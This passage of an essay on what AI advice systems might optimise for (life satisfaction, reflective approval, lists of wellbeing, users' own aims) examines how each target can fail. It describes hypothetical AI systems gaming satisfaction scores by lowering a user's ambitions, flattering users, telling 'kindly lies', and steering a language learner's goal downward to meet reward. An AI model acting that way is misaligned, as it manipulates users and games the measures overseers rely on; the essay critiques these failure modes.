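| Aims she sets herself | Encourage aims that are easy to reach | Let her change the goal or the mode (Anderson and colleagues), or choose another system (Laukkonen and colleagues) |

Life satisfaction is the easiest of the long-term targets to measure. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Anderson and colleagues recommend for research, asks people to rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7. One is that their life is close to their ideal. Suppose a woman who wants to be a novelist gives that statement a 3. A system could help her finish her novel, or it could gradually persuade her that a steady job and a garden are enough. Either might raise her answer to 6, but the second would be quicker and more reliable. The second might even be good advice.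 Her new answer wouldn't show whether her life had moved closer to her original ideal or the system had made her more satisfied by removing her unmet wants.

Kazeev and Phan say that an outcome, unlike a rater, can't be flattered. This is true of bankruptcy, but life satisfaction is a person's own opinion, which flattery can change. Regret has the same weakness, because a system can reduce it by persuading someone to be glad of a bad decision.

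Aiming at what people would want after careful thought seems safer, but an AI system with that aim could still lie to them or influence what they approve of. Kazeev and Phan discuss an ambitious version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), in which a system would do what humanity would want if humanity knew more and thought faster. They object that such a system might tell some kindly lies if it concluded that these wiser people would approve of them. A system can also influence a single user's approval without lying. If she does most of her reflecting in conversation with it, it has chosen many of the considerations she weighs.

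A list of goods is harder to cheat on because outsiders can check some of the items. For example, they can test whether a student can solve an equation without the computer. Autonomy is harder to check. Researchers often measure it by asking people whether they feel in control of their lives, and a Beta in Brave New World would say yes because of her conditioning.

With a list, somebody also has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a lonely man scores 6 out of 10 on each of Ruan and colleagues' six kinds of wellbeing. A chatbot companion raises his emotional score to 10, but he stops seeing people and his relational score falls to 3. His average rises from 6 to about 6.2. Ruan and colleagues mention a benchmark for AI systems' answers that uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a low score reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average.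 His geometric mean falls to about 5.8. But if his relational score had dropped only to 4, his geometric mean would have risen too, to 6.1. So each kind of wellbeing would still need a minimum score, and somebody would have to decide whether 4 was too low.

An AI system can influence users' aims even when users set those aims themselves, which looks like the best protection because nobody else decides what a good life is. A man learning French might begin by wanting to read Proust. The system is rewarded when he reaches his goal, so it praises him for ordering coffee and mentions Proust less and less. A year later he wants only enough French to get by on holiday, and he has met that goal. He could have changed his goal or switched systems at any time, but it never occurred to him.

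His case would be hard to detect by studying him alone, because people often drop an ambition for good reasons. It would be easier to detect in a study of ten thousand learners. If those using the system gave up on Proust much more often than similar learners without it, the system would be the likely cause. Ruan and colleagues ask for trials in which some people do without AI, and Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update. Researchers who did both could record what people wanted at the start as well as whether they later got what they wanted. Mond could never run such a trial, because nobody in the World State grows up without conditioning except by accident.

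### If nobody aims at wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues argue that a cautious company that chose not to optimise for wellbeing, because every target can go wrong, would still be optimising for something. Companies can cheaply measure whether people like a reply and come back for more, and investors care about both. Wellbeing is slow and expensive to measure. Unless someone sets another target, a commercial chatbot will tend to learn whatever keeps people talking, and this will also change its users without anyone checking how.

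Suppose two people can't sleep. One talks to a chatbot every night for a week, takes its advice to see a doctor and no longer needs the chatbot. The other talks to it every night for a year and still can't sleep. If the company measures success by counting conversations, it records 7 for the first person and 365 for the second, so the worse result looks about fifty times better. Ruan and colleagues expect companies to face more pressure to encourage use as they introduce advertising into AI assistants.

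A third option is to train a model to be accurate and honest and let users do what they like with the answers. Kazeev and Phan's limits would work this way if their goal of good results were dropped. This may be enough for questions about tax or chemistry. It is less helpful when a woman asks whether to leave her husband, because many honest replies are possible. Some would encourage her, some would discourage her, and some would send her to a friend. Whoever trains the model has to prefer some of these replies to others, and if the training relies on what users like, the company is again training the model on user ratings.

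Anderson and colleagues are right that a company selling personal advice can't avoid having a target, but that doesn't mean the company's own wellbeing mode would be much safer. The same managers would run it, the same investors would want people to keep paying, and the trick with the novelist would work on a questionnaire too. Anderson and colleagues would make providers disclose what each mode is optimised for and publish how often it agrees and disagrees with users. That would help outsiders notice flattery, but it would be less useful against a system that had honestly and politely lowered everyone's hopes.

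Making the AI coach optional protects people's freedom, but the people who most need a candid adviser may never choose one. Someone who loves being told she is right has little reason to switch the coach on. A provider could turn it on by default and let her switch it off, much as British employers enrol workers in pensions and let them opt out. But she may be more likely to switch off the coach than to leave a pension, because the coach will sometimes tell her things she doesn't want to hear, such as that she owes her sister an apology.
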